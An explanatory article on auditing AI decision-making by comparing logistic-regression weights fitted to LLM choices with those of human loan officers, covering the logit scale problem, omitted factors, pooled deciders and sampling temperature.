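# Comparing the fitted decision weights of AI models and the people they replace

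## What a fitted decision weight is

A fitted decision weight is a number that summarizes how strongly one feature of a case affects a decision. An analyst estimates it from a record of decisions, usually with a regression model, so the people who made the decisions do not have to explain their reasoning. Psychologists have long estimated such weights for clinicians, and economists for mortgage lenders. Researchers now do the same for large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots.

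The method is useful when an AI system takes over decisions that people used to make. A bank that hands its loan applications to an LLM will want to know whether the LLM follows the loan officers' policy. A policy here is the rule that gives the probability of each decision in each possible case. The rule uses probabilities because people, and often AI systems, do not always decide identical cases the same way. Nobody can observe a policy directly, but an auditor can fit the same statistical model to the officers' decisions and to the AI's, and then compare the coefficients. This is inexpensive and requires no access to the AI system's internals. It is much less clear what the auditor can conclude about the two policies from a match or mismatch between the coefficients.

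### From case files to coefficients

Suppose the officers at a small loan desk record whether each applicant has a high income and whether the applicant is in arrears, meaning behind on payments for an earlier debt. Judgment researchers call such recorded features cues. An auditor codes each cue as 1 for yes and 0 for no, and each decision as 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, which gives a spreadsheet with three columns. If a cue has more than two levels, the auditor has to choose how to code them. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), a study of how language models choose between options, codes low, medium and high as -1, 0 and 1. With this coding, the fitted model has to give the step from low to medium the same value as the step from medium to high.

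The auditor could now try to predict the probability of approval as a weighted sum of the cues, but a sum can run above 1 or below 0, and a probability cannot. Logistic regression avoids the problem by working with odds. The odds of approval are the probability of approval divided by the probability of refusal, so a probability of 0.8 means odds of 4. The natural logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds or logit, can take any value at all, and it is zero when approval and refusal are equally likely. The model sets this quantity equal to the weighted sum:

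log-odds of approval = b₀ + b₁ × (high income) + b₂ × (arrears)

The intercept b₀ is the log-odds for an applicant with neither feature. The coefficients b₁ and b₂ are the fitted weights. Log-odds of z correspond to a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Suppose the officers' intercept is 0 and their weights are 0.5 for high income and -1 for arrears. An applicant with neither feature has a 0.50 chance of approval. High income alone raises it to 0.62, and arrears alone lower it to 0.27. An applicant with both has log-odds of 0.5 - 1 = -0.5, or a probability of 0.38.

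In regressions on numerical ratings, *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* recommends reading a raw weight as the expected change in the rating per unit of the cue. In a logistic regression, the weight is the change in log-odds per unit of the cue. Few people have any feel for log-odds, so analysts often raise e to the power of the coefficient and report an odds ratio. The odds ratio for high income is e^0.5, so high income multiplies the odds of approval by about 1.65, with or without arrears. The odds ratio for arrears is about 0.37. An odds ratio is easy to misread as a ratio of probabilities. Arrears cut the odds to about 37% of their previous value, but they cut the probability from 0.50 to 0.27, a little over half its previous value.

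An auditor has to go in the other direction, from decisions to weights. Say the desk has decided 1,000 applications of each of the four kinds and approved 500 with neither feature, 622 with high income only, 269 with arrears only and 378 with both. The log-odds in the four groups are 0, 0.50, -1.00 and -0.50. High income adds 0.50 among applicants without arrears and 0.50 among applicants with them, so its weight is 0.50. Real records are seldom this obliging. The two differences will disagree somewhat, and a model with one weight per cue has to settle on a compromise. (If they disagree a lot, the analyst can add an interaction, a term that lets the effect of one cue depend on the other.)

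Software finds the compromise by maximum likelihood. Any candidate set of weights implies a probability for each decision on file. If the decisions are assumed to be independent, multiplying these probabilities gives the likelihood, which is how probable the whole record would be if the candidate weights were the true ones. The program adjusts the weights until it can't raise the likelihood any further. For example, if the officers approved four of ten applicants who had both high income and arrears, weights of 0.5 and -1 would give each approval a probability of 0.38 and each refusal 0.62. Weights of 0.5 and -0.25 would give 0.56 and 0.44. The record is about 1.7 times as probable under the first pair. That is weak evidence from ten files, but the ratio becomes enormous over thousands of files with the same pattern.

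Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, fitted the same kind of equation to 21 LLMs choosing the better of two responses. The cues were up to 87 attributes, such as clarity and correctness. Weights fitted to one half of a model's choices closely resembled weights fitted to the other half (reliabilities of 0.91 to 0.99), while weights from different models correlated at only 0.61 on average. The weights therefore reflect something stable about each model.

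A harder test requires a decider whose weights the experimenters already know. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, to make choices according to target weights, then ran a logistic regression on the choices. The fitted weights correlated with the targets at 0.84 and 0.87. This is encouraging, but a correlation stays the same if every fitted weight doubles, so these figures measure how well the regression recovered the pattern of the weights, not their size.

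### Policy capturing and Hoffman's warning

Regressing a person's judgments on the cues they were given is called policy capturing. The name comes from personnel researchers at Lackland Air Force Base in the early 1960s, who wanted to assign people to jobs by linear programming, a method for finding the best allocation. The method needed a value for every person in every job, and nobody could supply those values. Joe Ward, one of the researchers, recalled their reply in a message reproduced in the Brunswik Society's *Comments on the distinction between "policy capturing" and "judgment analysis"* (2022): in that case the Air Force could dismiss its job counselors and assign people at random. The counselors were presumably doing something useful, so a regression on their judgments might capture their policy and fill in the missing values.

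Ward's *Creating Mathematical Models of Judgment Processes* describes the general procedure, in which a policy maker assigns a number to each of a series of situations and the analyst derives the regression equation that best predicts those numbers. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, trace much of this research to the psychologist Kenneth Hammond's earlier studies of how clinicians use the information available to them. The researcher Tom Stewart objected to the new name, saying "We don't capture anything, we analyze judgment" in the Brunswik Society's discussion.

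Before the method had a name, the psychologist Paul Hoffman explained what it could not capture. In *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (1960), he modeled judgments as weighted sums of cues. Two judges rated the intelligence of 100 people, using nine pieces of information about each person. The best weighted sum correlated at 0.95 with one judge's ratings and at 0.83 with the other's. Both judges rated the same profiles again some days later, so Hoffman could measure their inconsistency. After he corrected for it, the weighted sum predicted the first judge's ratings almost perfectly.

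Even then, Hoffman wrote, "one cannot conclude that the mental process has been 'discovered.'" One reason is that different formulas can give identical answers. One judge might add two scores, X and Y, while another computes the square root of X² + Y² + 2XY. For positive scores the results are always the same, so no number of judgments could reveal which judge used which formula. Hoffman called a regression equation a "paramorphic" representation of a judge, borrowing the word from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula, CaCO₃, but different crystal structures, and mineralogists call calcite a paramorph of aragonite. A regression equation represents a judge in roughly the way that the chemical formula represents the crystal, accurately but without describing the underlying structure.

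In one of Hoffman's cases, a counseling psychologist rated people's sociability from eight test scores and described a complex method in which certain pairs of scores mattered only when both were extreme. A model that included those interactions correlated at 0.88 with the psychologist's ratings, while a plain weighted sum correlated at 0.91. The psychologist may have been thinking more simply than they believed, or they may have used the method they described and a weighted sum happens to imitate it well. The correlations are not enough to tell which, and the case involves only one psychologist.

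This warning is a limited problem for an audit, because two deciders that give the same approval probabilities on every possible case have the same policy by definition, however different their workings. Cao and colleagues similarly say that the weights of their LLM judges "describe the judge's behavior, not its internal computation." But an auditor cannot treat a weight of -1 on arrears as evidence that the AI reasons about arrears as a loan officer would.

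### Where the decisions come from

Auditors can get decisions from past case files, from constructed cases shown to people, and from queries to the AI system.

The advantage of case files is that they record real decisions. For *Mortgage Lending in Boston*, Munnell, Browne and colleagues (1992) at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston asked 131 lenders for 38 further facts about each of several thousand applications. They then fitted a logistic regression of denial to the 3,062 applications that remained after cleaning. They stressed that the model had to explain what lenders actually consider, not what they should consider. In the public data they started from, income was the only economic fact about each applicant, and Black and Hispanic applicants were denied 2.7 times as often as white applicants. Accounting for credit histories, debts and other facts reduced the ratio to about 1.6, although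 the lenders' decisions were the same. A weight fitted to case files always depends on the other cues in the model.

It also helps to check that the data record decisions rather than outcomes. *Whose Alignment?* (Weller and Barkett, 2026) compared the fitted weights of LLMs with those of two institutions, the European Court of Human Rights and a German lender. For the lender, it used a well-known dataset of 1,000 loans labeled good or bad and treated the labels as the credit officers' decisions. But according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected version of the data, the labels record whether borrowers complied with their contracts. Weights fitted to them therefore describe who repaid, not how the officers decided. These weights may still be useful for judging an AI's credit decisions, but the credit half of the study cannot show whether an AI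 follows the officers' policy. The court half does not have this problem because it uses actual rulings.

Researchers who construct the cases can control what varies between them. In *Generous to Men or Harsh to Women?*, Jung (2025) gave 720 loan officers in Egypt past loan applications with randomly assigned names. The officers approved the same application 6.2% more often when it had a male name. Because the names were random, nothing else in the application can explain the gap. But people may decide differently in an exercise than when real money is at stake.

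Queries to an AI system are by far the cheapest source of data, since an auditor can submit any case, real or invented, as often as the budget allows. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) did this with invented freelancer profiles in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*. An auditor can also send the AI exactly the cases that people have already decided, which is usually the most valuable way to use it when comparing policies.

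### Two questions for an audit

The question "Does the AI follow the officers' policy?" could mean two things. It could ask whether the AI trades off the cues as the officers did, such as how much extra income makes up for arrears, or whether it decides the same cases the same way. *XChoice* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between fitted weights, which describe the trade-offs behind decisions, and match rates, which count agreements. An AI that does one often does the other. In Weller and Barkett's court study, the models whose weights most resembled the court's also tended to reach the court's verdicts, with a correlation of 0.85 across ten models and three ways of prompting them.

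They can also come apart. Suppose the loan desk tries out two AI systems, both with an intercept of 0. AI A has fitted weights of 2 for high income and -4 for arrears. AI B has 0.5 and -0.25. The approval probabilities are:

| Applicant | Officers (0.5, -1) | AI A (2, -4) | AI B (0.5, -0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| High income only | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Arrears only | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.44 |
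| High income and arrears | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.56 |

Model A leans the same way as the officers on every kind of applicant, and has no leaning where they have none. Model B leans the opposite way on applicants with high income and arrears, the only kind for whom the cues conflict. The officers and A tend to refuse these applicants because they count arrears twice as much as high income, while B tends to approve them because it counts arrears half as much. An auditor who compares the coefficients one by one will still prefer B, because its income weight equals the officers' and both of A's weights are four times theirs.

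A still does not have the officers' policy in the strict sense. Of 100 applicants with high income and arrears, the officers would approve about 38 and A about 12, even though A weighs the cues in the same proportion as the officers do. Lerman and Dover (2025) report a similar pattern in *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*. They gave people and five LLMs the same descriptions of a senior manager and asked how far they would trust the manager. Describing the manager as highly competent instead of incompetent raised the LLMs' scores by 3.58 points on average and the human scores by 1.57. For benevolence the figures were 3.29 and 1.49, and for integrity 3.22 and 1.28. The LLMs' responses were more than twice as large as the humans' on all three traits, but the relative sizes of the three effects were roughly the same.

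Those were ratings, and a rating point is the same unit for every judge. Yes-or-no decisions have no such unit, and a logit coefficient also depends on the scale, meaning the size of all influences on the decisions other than the cues in the model. A's larger weights could therefore mean that A responds more strongly to income and arrears, or that other influences on its decisions are smaller. In 1960, Hoffman described a version of this problem in regressions on ratings with standardized weights. Comparing judges' weights directly "is not meaningful," Hoffman wrote, because the equation accounts for more of some judges' judgment than of others'.

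## Why a logit coefficient mixes weight with residual variation

An analyst who models ratings can answer Hoffman's complaint by reporting raw weights instead of standardized ones. This does not help with yes-or-no decisions, because logit coefficients depend on the scale of the residual variation, which makes them "inherently standardized," according to *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups* (Allison, 1999). In Allison's example of biochemists' careers, each published article seemed to raise a man's odds of promotion about twice as much as a woman's. The difference might have reflected unfair treatment, or only that factors missing from the data mattered more to the women's promotions.

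### Dividing by a scale that nobody observes

Suppose that every loan application has a latent score, a continuous number that nobody records, and that the officers approve the loan when the score is above zero. The score is a weighted sum of the cues plus a residual:

latent score = a₀ + a₁ × (high income) + a₂ × (arrears) + s × u

Here a₁ and a₂ are the underlying weights. The term u is a random draw from the standard logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of about 1.81. It stands for everything that moves the decision apart from the two cues, and the scale s makes this residual variation larger or smaller. (If the officers used a threshold other than zero, only the intercept would change.)

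Dividing the whole score by s does not change which applications come out above zero, since s is positive. So the officers approve whenever

a₀/s + (a₁/s) × (high income) + (a₂/s) × (arrears) + u > 0

We write z for everything before the u in this expression. A draw from the standard logistic distribution exceeds -z with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), the formula that converts log-odds into a probability. Therefore z is the log-odds of approval, and the fitted weight of high income estimates the ratio a₁/s, not a₁ alone.

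This is how the officers and AI A from the loan desk can have such different coefficients. Let both have an intercept of 0 and underlying weights of 1 for high income and -2 for arrears, but let the officers have four times as much residual variation:

| Decider | Underlying weights | Scale | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers | 1, -2 | 2 | 0.5, -1 |
| AI A | 1, -2 | 0.5 | 2, -4 |
| AI A, alternative account | 4, -8 | 2 | 2, -4 |

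For an applicant with high income and arrears, the weighted sum of the cues is -1 for both deciders, so the residual has to add more than 1 for the application to be approved. For the officers this happens when u is above 0.5, which has a probability of 0.38. For A it happens only when u is above 2, which has a probability of 0.12. A is less likely to approve this applicant because its residual varies less.

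The last row of the table is hard to interpret because A might have the officers' residual variation and respond four times as strongly to both cues, and its decisions would look exactly the same. Collecting more decisions would not help. *Quantifying Theory in Politics* (2023) shows that, for the logit model in general, dividing the weights and the residual by the same number leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, so even a researcher who knew that distribution perfectly could not recover the original weights. Logit software sets s to 1 for every decider, a convention that no evidence supports. Models that let the scale vary can estimate it only in relative terms. One option in *A penalized heteroskedastic ordered probit model for DIF (measurement invariance) testing* (2026), a paper on comparing survey answers across cultures, is to fix one reference group's standard deviation at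 1 and measure the other groups against it.

Linear regression avoids this difficulty because it estimates weights and residual variation separately. If the officers rated each application on a numerical scale, an auditor could estimate the weight of high income from the difference between average ratings, and the residual variation from the scatter of ratings around those averages. For a second decider with the same weights but more scatter, the auditor would estimate the same raw weights, but less precisely. Yes-or-no decisions have no separate scatter to measure, because the approval rate determines their variance. If the officers approve 38% of a group of applicants, the variance of those decisions is 0.38 × 0.62, whether the officers are inconsistent, are using unrecorded information, or regard the group as borderline.

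This algebra is not new, but a researcher could easily finish training without learning it. Social science methods textbooks routinely recommend logit models for binary outcomes, and Breen, Karlson and Holm (2018), in *Interpreting and Understanding Logits, Probits, and Other Nonlinear Probability Models*, complain that these books take little or no account of some 30 years of work on these problems.

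### A factor missing from the spreadsheet

The same result follows without assuming a latent score. Suppose the officers phone each applicant's employer for a reference but don't record the reply. Half of the references are strong and half are weak, both among applicants with high income and among those without it. A strong reference adds 1 to the log-odds of approval, a weak one subtracts 1, and high income adds 1. This example leaves out arrears for now.

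High income raises the probability of approval from 0.27 to 0.50 among applicants with weak references, and from 0.73 to 0.88 among those with strong references. An auditor who cannot see the references sees only the averages, 0.50 without high income and 0.69 with it. These correspond to log-odds of 0 and 0.80, so the fitted weight of high income is 0.80, although high income adds 1 to every applicant's log-odds.

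The shrinkage follows a simple formula in the probit model, a close relative of the logit in which the residual has a normal distribution with a variance of 1. Let the missing factor also be normal with a variance of 1, let it be unrelated to the cues, and let k be its weight. An auditor who has no record of the factor has to count it as residual. It adds k² to the residual variance, which becomes 1 + k², so the standard deviation is √(1 + k²). Probit software still assumes a standard deviation of 1, and every weight comes out divided by the true one:

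fitted weight = underlying weight / √(1 + k²)

The fitted weights are 71% of the underlying ones when k is 1, and 45% when k is 2. Allison notes that the same formula is a close approximation for the logit model if the missing factor has a logistic distribution.

Leaving the references out of the logit model shrinks the weight of income, even though the references are unrelated to income. This tends to surprise people trained on linear regression, because omitting a factor from a linear model biases the other weights only if the factor is correlated with the cues. Mood (2010), in *Logistic Regression*, found a mistake on this point in a standard reference work on the method.

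In Mood's invented data on who goes to university, intelligence and sex both affect the outcome and are unrelated to each other. The fitted weight on intelligence is 0.80 when it is the only cue in the model and 0.99 when sex is added. Mood then ran 1,000 simulations in which a cue had a true weight of 1 and the model left out a second, unrelated cue. The average estimate for the first cue was 0.95 when the missing cue had a weight of 0.5, 0.84 when it had a weight of 1, and 0.61 when it had a weight of 2. These averages are slightly lower than the 0.97, 0.88 and 0.67 that the logit version of the formula gives, because the combined residual no longer has a logistic distribution.

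Weights from models with different cues are therefore not comparable, even if both models describe the same decisions. This matters because researchers often add a control variable to see how a coefficient changes. If an auditor adds length of employment to the officers' model and it predicts the decisions better, less variation is left in the residual and every weight grows in size. The weight of arrears could therefore go from -1 to -1.2 even if employment had not been hiding any of the effect of arrears. Karlson, Holm and Breen (2012), in *Comparing Regression Coefficients Between Models using Logit and Probit*, call this "rescaling" and offer a method for separating it from the effect of correlated variables.

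A weight that moves towards zero is easier to interpret. Rescaling from an added cue can only enlarge the other weights, so if the weight of arrears shrinks when employment is added, the correlation between the two must be responsible, and the shrinkage probably understates its influence. A weight that doesn't change proves little, because the effects of rescaling and correlation may have canceled out. An audit should therefore fit exactly the same cues for both deciders. If an auditor takes the officers' weights from an old report with twelve cues and compares them with an AI's weights from a model with five, the mismatch in cues itself introduces a difference of scale.

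Comparing the AI with the officers requires fitting the same cues to both, but their coefficients can still be on different scales. The five cues may account for nearly all of the AI's decisions and much less of the officers'.

### What the scale cannot change

Some conclusions do not depend on s. If an underlying weight is zero, dividing it by s leaves it at zero, so the usual significance tests remain valid tests of whether a cue has any effect. Dividing by s also cannot change a weight's sign, because s is always positive. Allison points out that a real change of sign between two groups cannot come from unequal residual variation. If arrears lower the officers' chances of approving a loan and raise the AI's, the two policies differ, provided the estimates are precise enough to rule out chance. And since s divides every weight in a model, it does not affect the ranking of the weights or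 the ratios between them.

These guarantees hold whatever a decider's scale is, but only if that scale is the same for every case the decider handles. Suppose a guarantor adds 0.5 to the officers' latent score, but the officers are also less consistent about guaranteed loans. Applicants without a guarantor have an average score of 2 and a scale of 1, which gives log-odds of 2 and an approval probability of 0.88. Applicants with a guarantor have an average score of 2.5 and a scale of 2, which gives log-odds of 1.25 and a probability of 0.78. The fitted weight of a guarantor is therefore -0.75, even though a guarantor raises the latent score. If a guarantor had no effect on the average score, the fitted weight would be -1, and with enough files it would be statistically significant.

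Kuha and Mills, who criticize Allison's conclusions, derive this possibility in general form. They argue, fairly, that anyone who cares about latent scores should worry about it more than about comparing groups, because it can arise within a single group. The fitted weight still correctly describes the officers' approvals here, since they do approve guaranteed loans less often.

### The objection that the latent score is a fiction

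In *On Group Comparisons With Logistic Regression Models*, Kuha and Mills (2020) accept the mathematics but argue that it usually doesn't matter. They agree that if two groups have different scales, comparing their underlying weights through logit coefficients is like measuring one group in inches and the other in centimeters. But they argue that this is an error only for a researcher studying the latent score. A researcher studying the decisions already has a common unit, because approval and refusal mean the same thing in both groups.

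Their example is a pair of flawless randomized experiments. A treatment raises the success rate from 20% to 60% in group A and from 50% to 80% in group B. The odds ratios are 6 and 4, so the treatment has the larger effect in A. Its effect on some hidden propensity to succeed might still be larger in B. If the residual variation in B were twice that in A, the underlying weights would be 1.79 in A and 2.77 in B. Nobody would call the comparison of odds ratios misleading just because of that possibility.

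The dispute is older than logistic regression. In *The Logit Model Measurement Problem*, Fillmore-Patrick (2024) traces it to the statisticians Karl Pearson and George Udny Yule, who disagreed in the early twentieth century about how to measure the association between two yes-or-no variables. Pearson thought a record of deaths and recoveries was a crude record of an underlying quantity, the severity of each attack of the disease. Yule replied that such a quantity was "unnecessary and unverifiable." Fillmore-Patrick thinks Pearson's reading fails for logit models even if the latent quantity exists, because the fixed residual variance makes their outputs incomparable as measurements.

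Kuha and Mills agree with Yule in most cases. They looked at 84 articles with a binary outcome that cited Mood's warning and found none that distinguished the outcome from a latent variable behind it. Most of the articles studied events such as death, marriage or unemployment. In 17% of them, a latent quantity such as trust or pain could plausibly have been of interest, but nearly all of these had measured it on a finer scale and then reduced it to two categories. Kuha and Mills recommend that researchers interested in a latent quantity measure it with several indicators.

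Kuha and Mills also answer the argument from missing factors. In one of their examples, a treatment doubles the odds of success among men and among women, but the odds ratio for both groups combined is 1.86. Mood would regard 1.86 as an underestimate of the effect on each person, while Kuha and Mills regard it as the correct effect for a different population, the mixed one. Every average effect depends on the group being averaged, and there is no single true effect behind them all. On this view, the auditor's 0.80 for high income is correct for applicants whose references are unknown.

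In *Logistic regression*, Buis (2015) argues that weights should respond to residual variation. If decisions about one group are more predictable, their probabilities can lie closer to 0 and 1, so each cue can have a larger effect. But Buis agrees with Mood that weights from models with different cues are not comparable.

The most direct reply is from Tutz (2019), in *Modelling Heterogeneity*. Tutz also treats the latent score as hypothetical, but says that researchers who compare groups in the ordinary way assume equal residual variation, whether or not they mention it. Kuha and Mills mostly discuss models with one explanatory variable, where Tutz agrees that weight and scale cannot be separated. Several cues give more information for separating them, because a difference of scale multiplies all the weights by the same factor, while a difference in how a decider treats one cue does not.

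### How far the objection holds for an audit

Kuha and Mills are largely right if the auditor wants to know whether the AI approves and refuses the same cases as the officers. Of every 100 applicants with high income and arrears, A would refuse about 26 more than the officers would, and those applicants are no better off if the cause is A's smaller residual variation. The scale of A's weights is therefore part of its policy. Dividing the weights by four to "correct" them would give the officers' coefficients but conceal a real difference in treatment.

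Even so, the weights are a poor way to express that difference. A's weight for high income is four times the officers', but among applicants in arrears, high income raises A's approval probability by only 10 percentage points, compared with 11 for the officers. Among applicants without arrears, it raises A's by 38 points and the officers' by 12. *Is the Effect Larger in Group A or B?* (Bloome and Ang, 2022) studies this kind of reversal, in which one group has the larger effect on one scale and the smaller effect on another, and provides inequalities for detecting it. Effects on a binary outcome are therefore comparable only if the auditor specifies the measure of effect and the applicants it applies to.

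For questions about trade-offs, the mixture of weight and scale is a real source of error. High income multiplies A's odds of approval by about 7.4 and the officers' by 1.65. With correct estimation, this is a sound comparison of the two effects, but it doesn't show that A and the officers make the same trade-off.

The trade-off question also doesn't require a belief in latent scores. Suppose the desk recorded income in bands, with each band adding 0.5 to the officers' log-odds and 2 to A's. With either decider, an applicant in arrears would then need an income two bands higher to have the same chance of approval as an applicant without arrears. This comparison concerns approval probabilities, which Kuha and Mills accept as legitimate objects of study. They omit this case when they argue that either the latent score is real or there is no problem.

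Their objection does defeat the stronger claim that A gives arrears exactly the same weight as the officers do in absolute terms. The underlying weights of 1 and -2 were stipulated, and the alternative account in the table fits A's decisions equally well. Some lenders calculate a numerical score and approve everyone above a cutoff, in which case the auditor should analyze the score directly. Otherwise the auditor could follow the advice to use several indicators, and ask the officers and the AI for a risk rating, a loan limit and an interest rate on each application. This works only if at least two of the indicators relate to the latent score in the same way for the officers and the AI. That assumption would be hard to justify for people and language models, since the LLMs' larger responses in Lerman and Dover's trust study may mean that they use rating scales differently.

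Another difficulty, which also affects the comparison of decisions, is that the auditor cannot tell from the fitted weights whether the rest of a decider's behavior is noise or information. Suppose the officers still phone employers, so that their fitted weight for high income is 0.80, and the desk tries an AI that never learns what the employers said. The AI adds 0.80 to the log-odds for high income and otherwise decides at random. The officers and the AI have identical fitted weights and identical approval rates for every entry in the spreadsheet. But an applicant with high income and a weak reference has a 0.50 chance of approval with the officers and a 0.69 chance with the AI. With a strong reference, the chances are 0.88 and 0.69. Kuha and Mills could fairly say that the weights are correct for applicants whose references are unknown, but the officers knew the references.

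## Where residual variation comes from in people and in AI systems

An auditor can test whether a decision-maker's residual variation is noise by submitting the same case twice. If the chance of approval is p and the two decisions are independent, they agree with probability p² + (1 - p)². Among applicants with high income, the officers who phone employers would repeat 50% of their decisions when the reference is weak and 79% when it is strong, or about 65% overall. The AI that never learns what the employers said would repeat only 57%. The officers are more consistent than the AI, despite having the same fitted weights, because some of their residual variation comes from what the employers said rather than from noise.

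### Inconsistency and missing information

Professionals sometimes reach different conclusions from identical evidence. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) retested 72 examiners after about seven months, on 25 pairs of prints each, in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*. The examiners repeated 89.1% of their decisions that two prints matched and 90.1% of their decisions that two prints did not match. Most of the changed decisions became "inconclusive." Handwriting examiners were less consistent in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons*, giving exactly the same conclusion in 68% of 620 repeated comparisons. They completely reversed their conclusion in only 1%, so most of the inconsistency was in how strongly they stated it.

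These rates depend on how many answers are available and how hard the cases are. For a yes-or-no decision, a decider would have a repeat rate of 90% if every case had a 95% chance of going one way, or if 80% of the cases were obvious and the rest were coin tosses. An auditor therefore needs to know which cases people change their minds about. Borrowing a figure from another profession would also be unwise. Ashton (2000) reviewed retest studies in fields from medicine to weather forecasting, found that average reliability differed between fields, and called knowledge of the subject "quite meager."

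Some inconsistency in people's decisions follows a pattern, such as the time of day. In *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue*, Baer and Schnall (2021) analyzed 26,501 requests to restructure business loans, decided by 30 credit officers at one bank in a single month. After a logistic regression accounted for recorded risk factors and for who made the decision, the chance of approval for a typical request fell from 36% before 11 a.m. to 32% between 1 and 2 p.m. If an auditor leaves out the time of day, this drift becomes part of the residual variation, although a drift this small would barely change the other weights.

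Missing information can matter much more. *Making Sense of Soft Information Interpretation* describes a credit union whose loan officers rely largely on what they learn privately from their relationships with borrowers. In Agarwal, Morais and colleagues' *Noisy Experts?* (2024), US bank examiners gave about half the weight in their overall ratings to their subjective assessment of the quality of a bank's management.

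Agarwal and colleagues also separated information from noise without repeating any cases. They predicted each rating from the bank's measurable characteristics and studied the residual. The residual helped predict near-term changes in the bank's condition, so it contained real information. It also differed predictably between examiners. Banks rotate among examiners, so no examiner should consistently get the worse banks, and these differences are therefore unlikely to be information about the banks.

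### Several officers treated as one

An auditor who pools the decisions of several officers adds their disagreements to the residual variation. Suppose two officers both give a cue x a weight of 2, but one is lenient, with an intercept of 2, and the other is strict, with an intercept of -2. They decide equal numbers of similar applications, with these approval probabilities:

| Cue | Lenient officer | Strict officer | Both together |
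|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| x = 1 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.74 |

The pooled log-odds are 0 when x is 0 and 1.05 when x is 1. The pooled weight is therefore about 1.05, roughly half the weight each officer uses. The cause is the same as with the unrecorded references, except that the missing factor is now the officer's identity.

Real officers can differ by this much. In Baer and Schnall's regression, the effects of individual officers on the log-odds ranged from -1.47 to 2.27, each relative to a colleague of the same seniority. The officer at the top had almost ten times the colleague's odds of approving a request with the same recorded features, though some of the gap could reflect unrecorded differences between the requests they handled. Baer and Schnall gave each officer a separate intercept, and doing the same in the example would recover the weight of 2.

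Whether an auditor should do this depends on what the AI is meant to imitate. An AI with an intercept of 0 and a weight of 2, which looks like a reasonable average of the two officers, would approve 88% of applicants with x = 1, while the desk approves 74%. To reproduce the desk's approval rates, the AI would need a weight of 1.05, which neither officer has.

Separate intercepts are not enough if the officers also weigh cues differently. Agarwal and colleagues found such differences even for relatively objective matters such as a bank's capital. If two officers have intercepts of 0 and weights of 3 and 1, the pooled weight is 1.67, below their average of 2. With enough decisions from each officer, the auditor can fit a separate model for each and check whether the AI's weights fall within the officers' range.

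### Temperature as the scale

In language models, one source of residual variation is a setting called the temperature. An LLM writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a score for every possible next token and then draws one token at random. Confusingly, engineers call these scores logits. If token i has the score uᵢ and the temperature is T, the probability of drawing it is

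P(i) = e^(uᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(uⱼ/T)

This formula is the softmax rule. Suppose the model has to answer A to approve a loan and B to refuse it. The sum in the denominator is the same for both answers, so it cancels from the odds:

log-odds of approval = (u_A - u_B) / T

If each cue changes the gap between the two scores by a fixed amount, those amounts correspond to the underlying weights, and the temperature T corresponds to the scale. Halving T doubles every coefficient, including the intercept.

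Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, prove that this correspondence is exact. They compare the softmax rule with the random utility model, in which a decider adds a random shock to the value of each option and takes the option with the highest total. Let the values be the model's scores and let each shock be T × ε, where ε is an independent draw from the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. The decider then chooses A whenever

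ε_B < g + ε_A, where g = (u_A - u_B) / T

For a given ε_A, the Gumbel formula gives the probability of choosing A as exp(-e⁻ᵍ × t), where t = e^(-ε_A). Since ε_A is a Gumbel draw, t has an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. Averaging over t gives 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵍ), which is the softmax probability of A.

The latent score and its logistic residual are assumptions when the model is fitted to people's decisions. An LLM that answers with one token actually computes a score for each answer, and its sampling rule supplies the residual, so Yule's complaint that such quantities cannot be verified does not apply to it.

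AI A at the loan desk could be a model of this kind. If high income raises its score gap by 1 and arrears lower it by 2, a temperature of 0.5 produces A's fitted weights of 2 and -4. At a temperature of 2, the same model would have weights of 0.5 and -1, and its approval probabilities would match the officers' for all four kinds of applicant.

The result requires a sampler that does not discard unlikely answers. Answers other than A and B are harmless, because an auditor can drop them without changing the odds between the two. As *DoubtLess* (2026) explains, samplers usually apply the temperature and then cut the list of candidate tokens. One cut, top-p, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The recommended p for Alibaba's Qwen3 models is 0.95 when they reason. If approval has a probability of 0.96, this cut removes refusal. Buchanan and Foster set p to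 1 to avoid the problem. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives the answer with the highest score, and fitted weights can become infinite.

Models can have very different coefficients even at the same temperature. Buchanan and Foster had 12 models choose between pairs of investment portfolios, each with a stated expected return and standard deviation. With the risk term in their equation held constant, an extra percentage point of return raised the log-odds of choosing a portfolio by 0.039 for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and by 1.482 for Google's Gemma 4 31B, both at a temperature of 1.

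### When a model reasons before answering

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and the temperature then affects every token of the reasoning as well as the answer. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) gives the probability of answer y to question x as a sum over every possible reasoning trace z:

P(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) × P(z | x)

*Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) similarly treats the reasoning trace as a hidden variable, and each trace leads to its own distribution over answers. An auditor who combines answers from different traces is in effect pooling the decisions of many officers, one for each trace.

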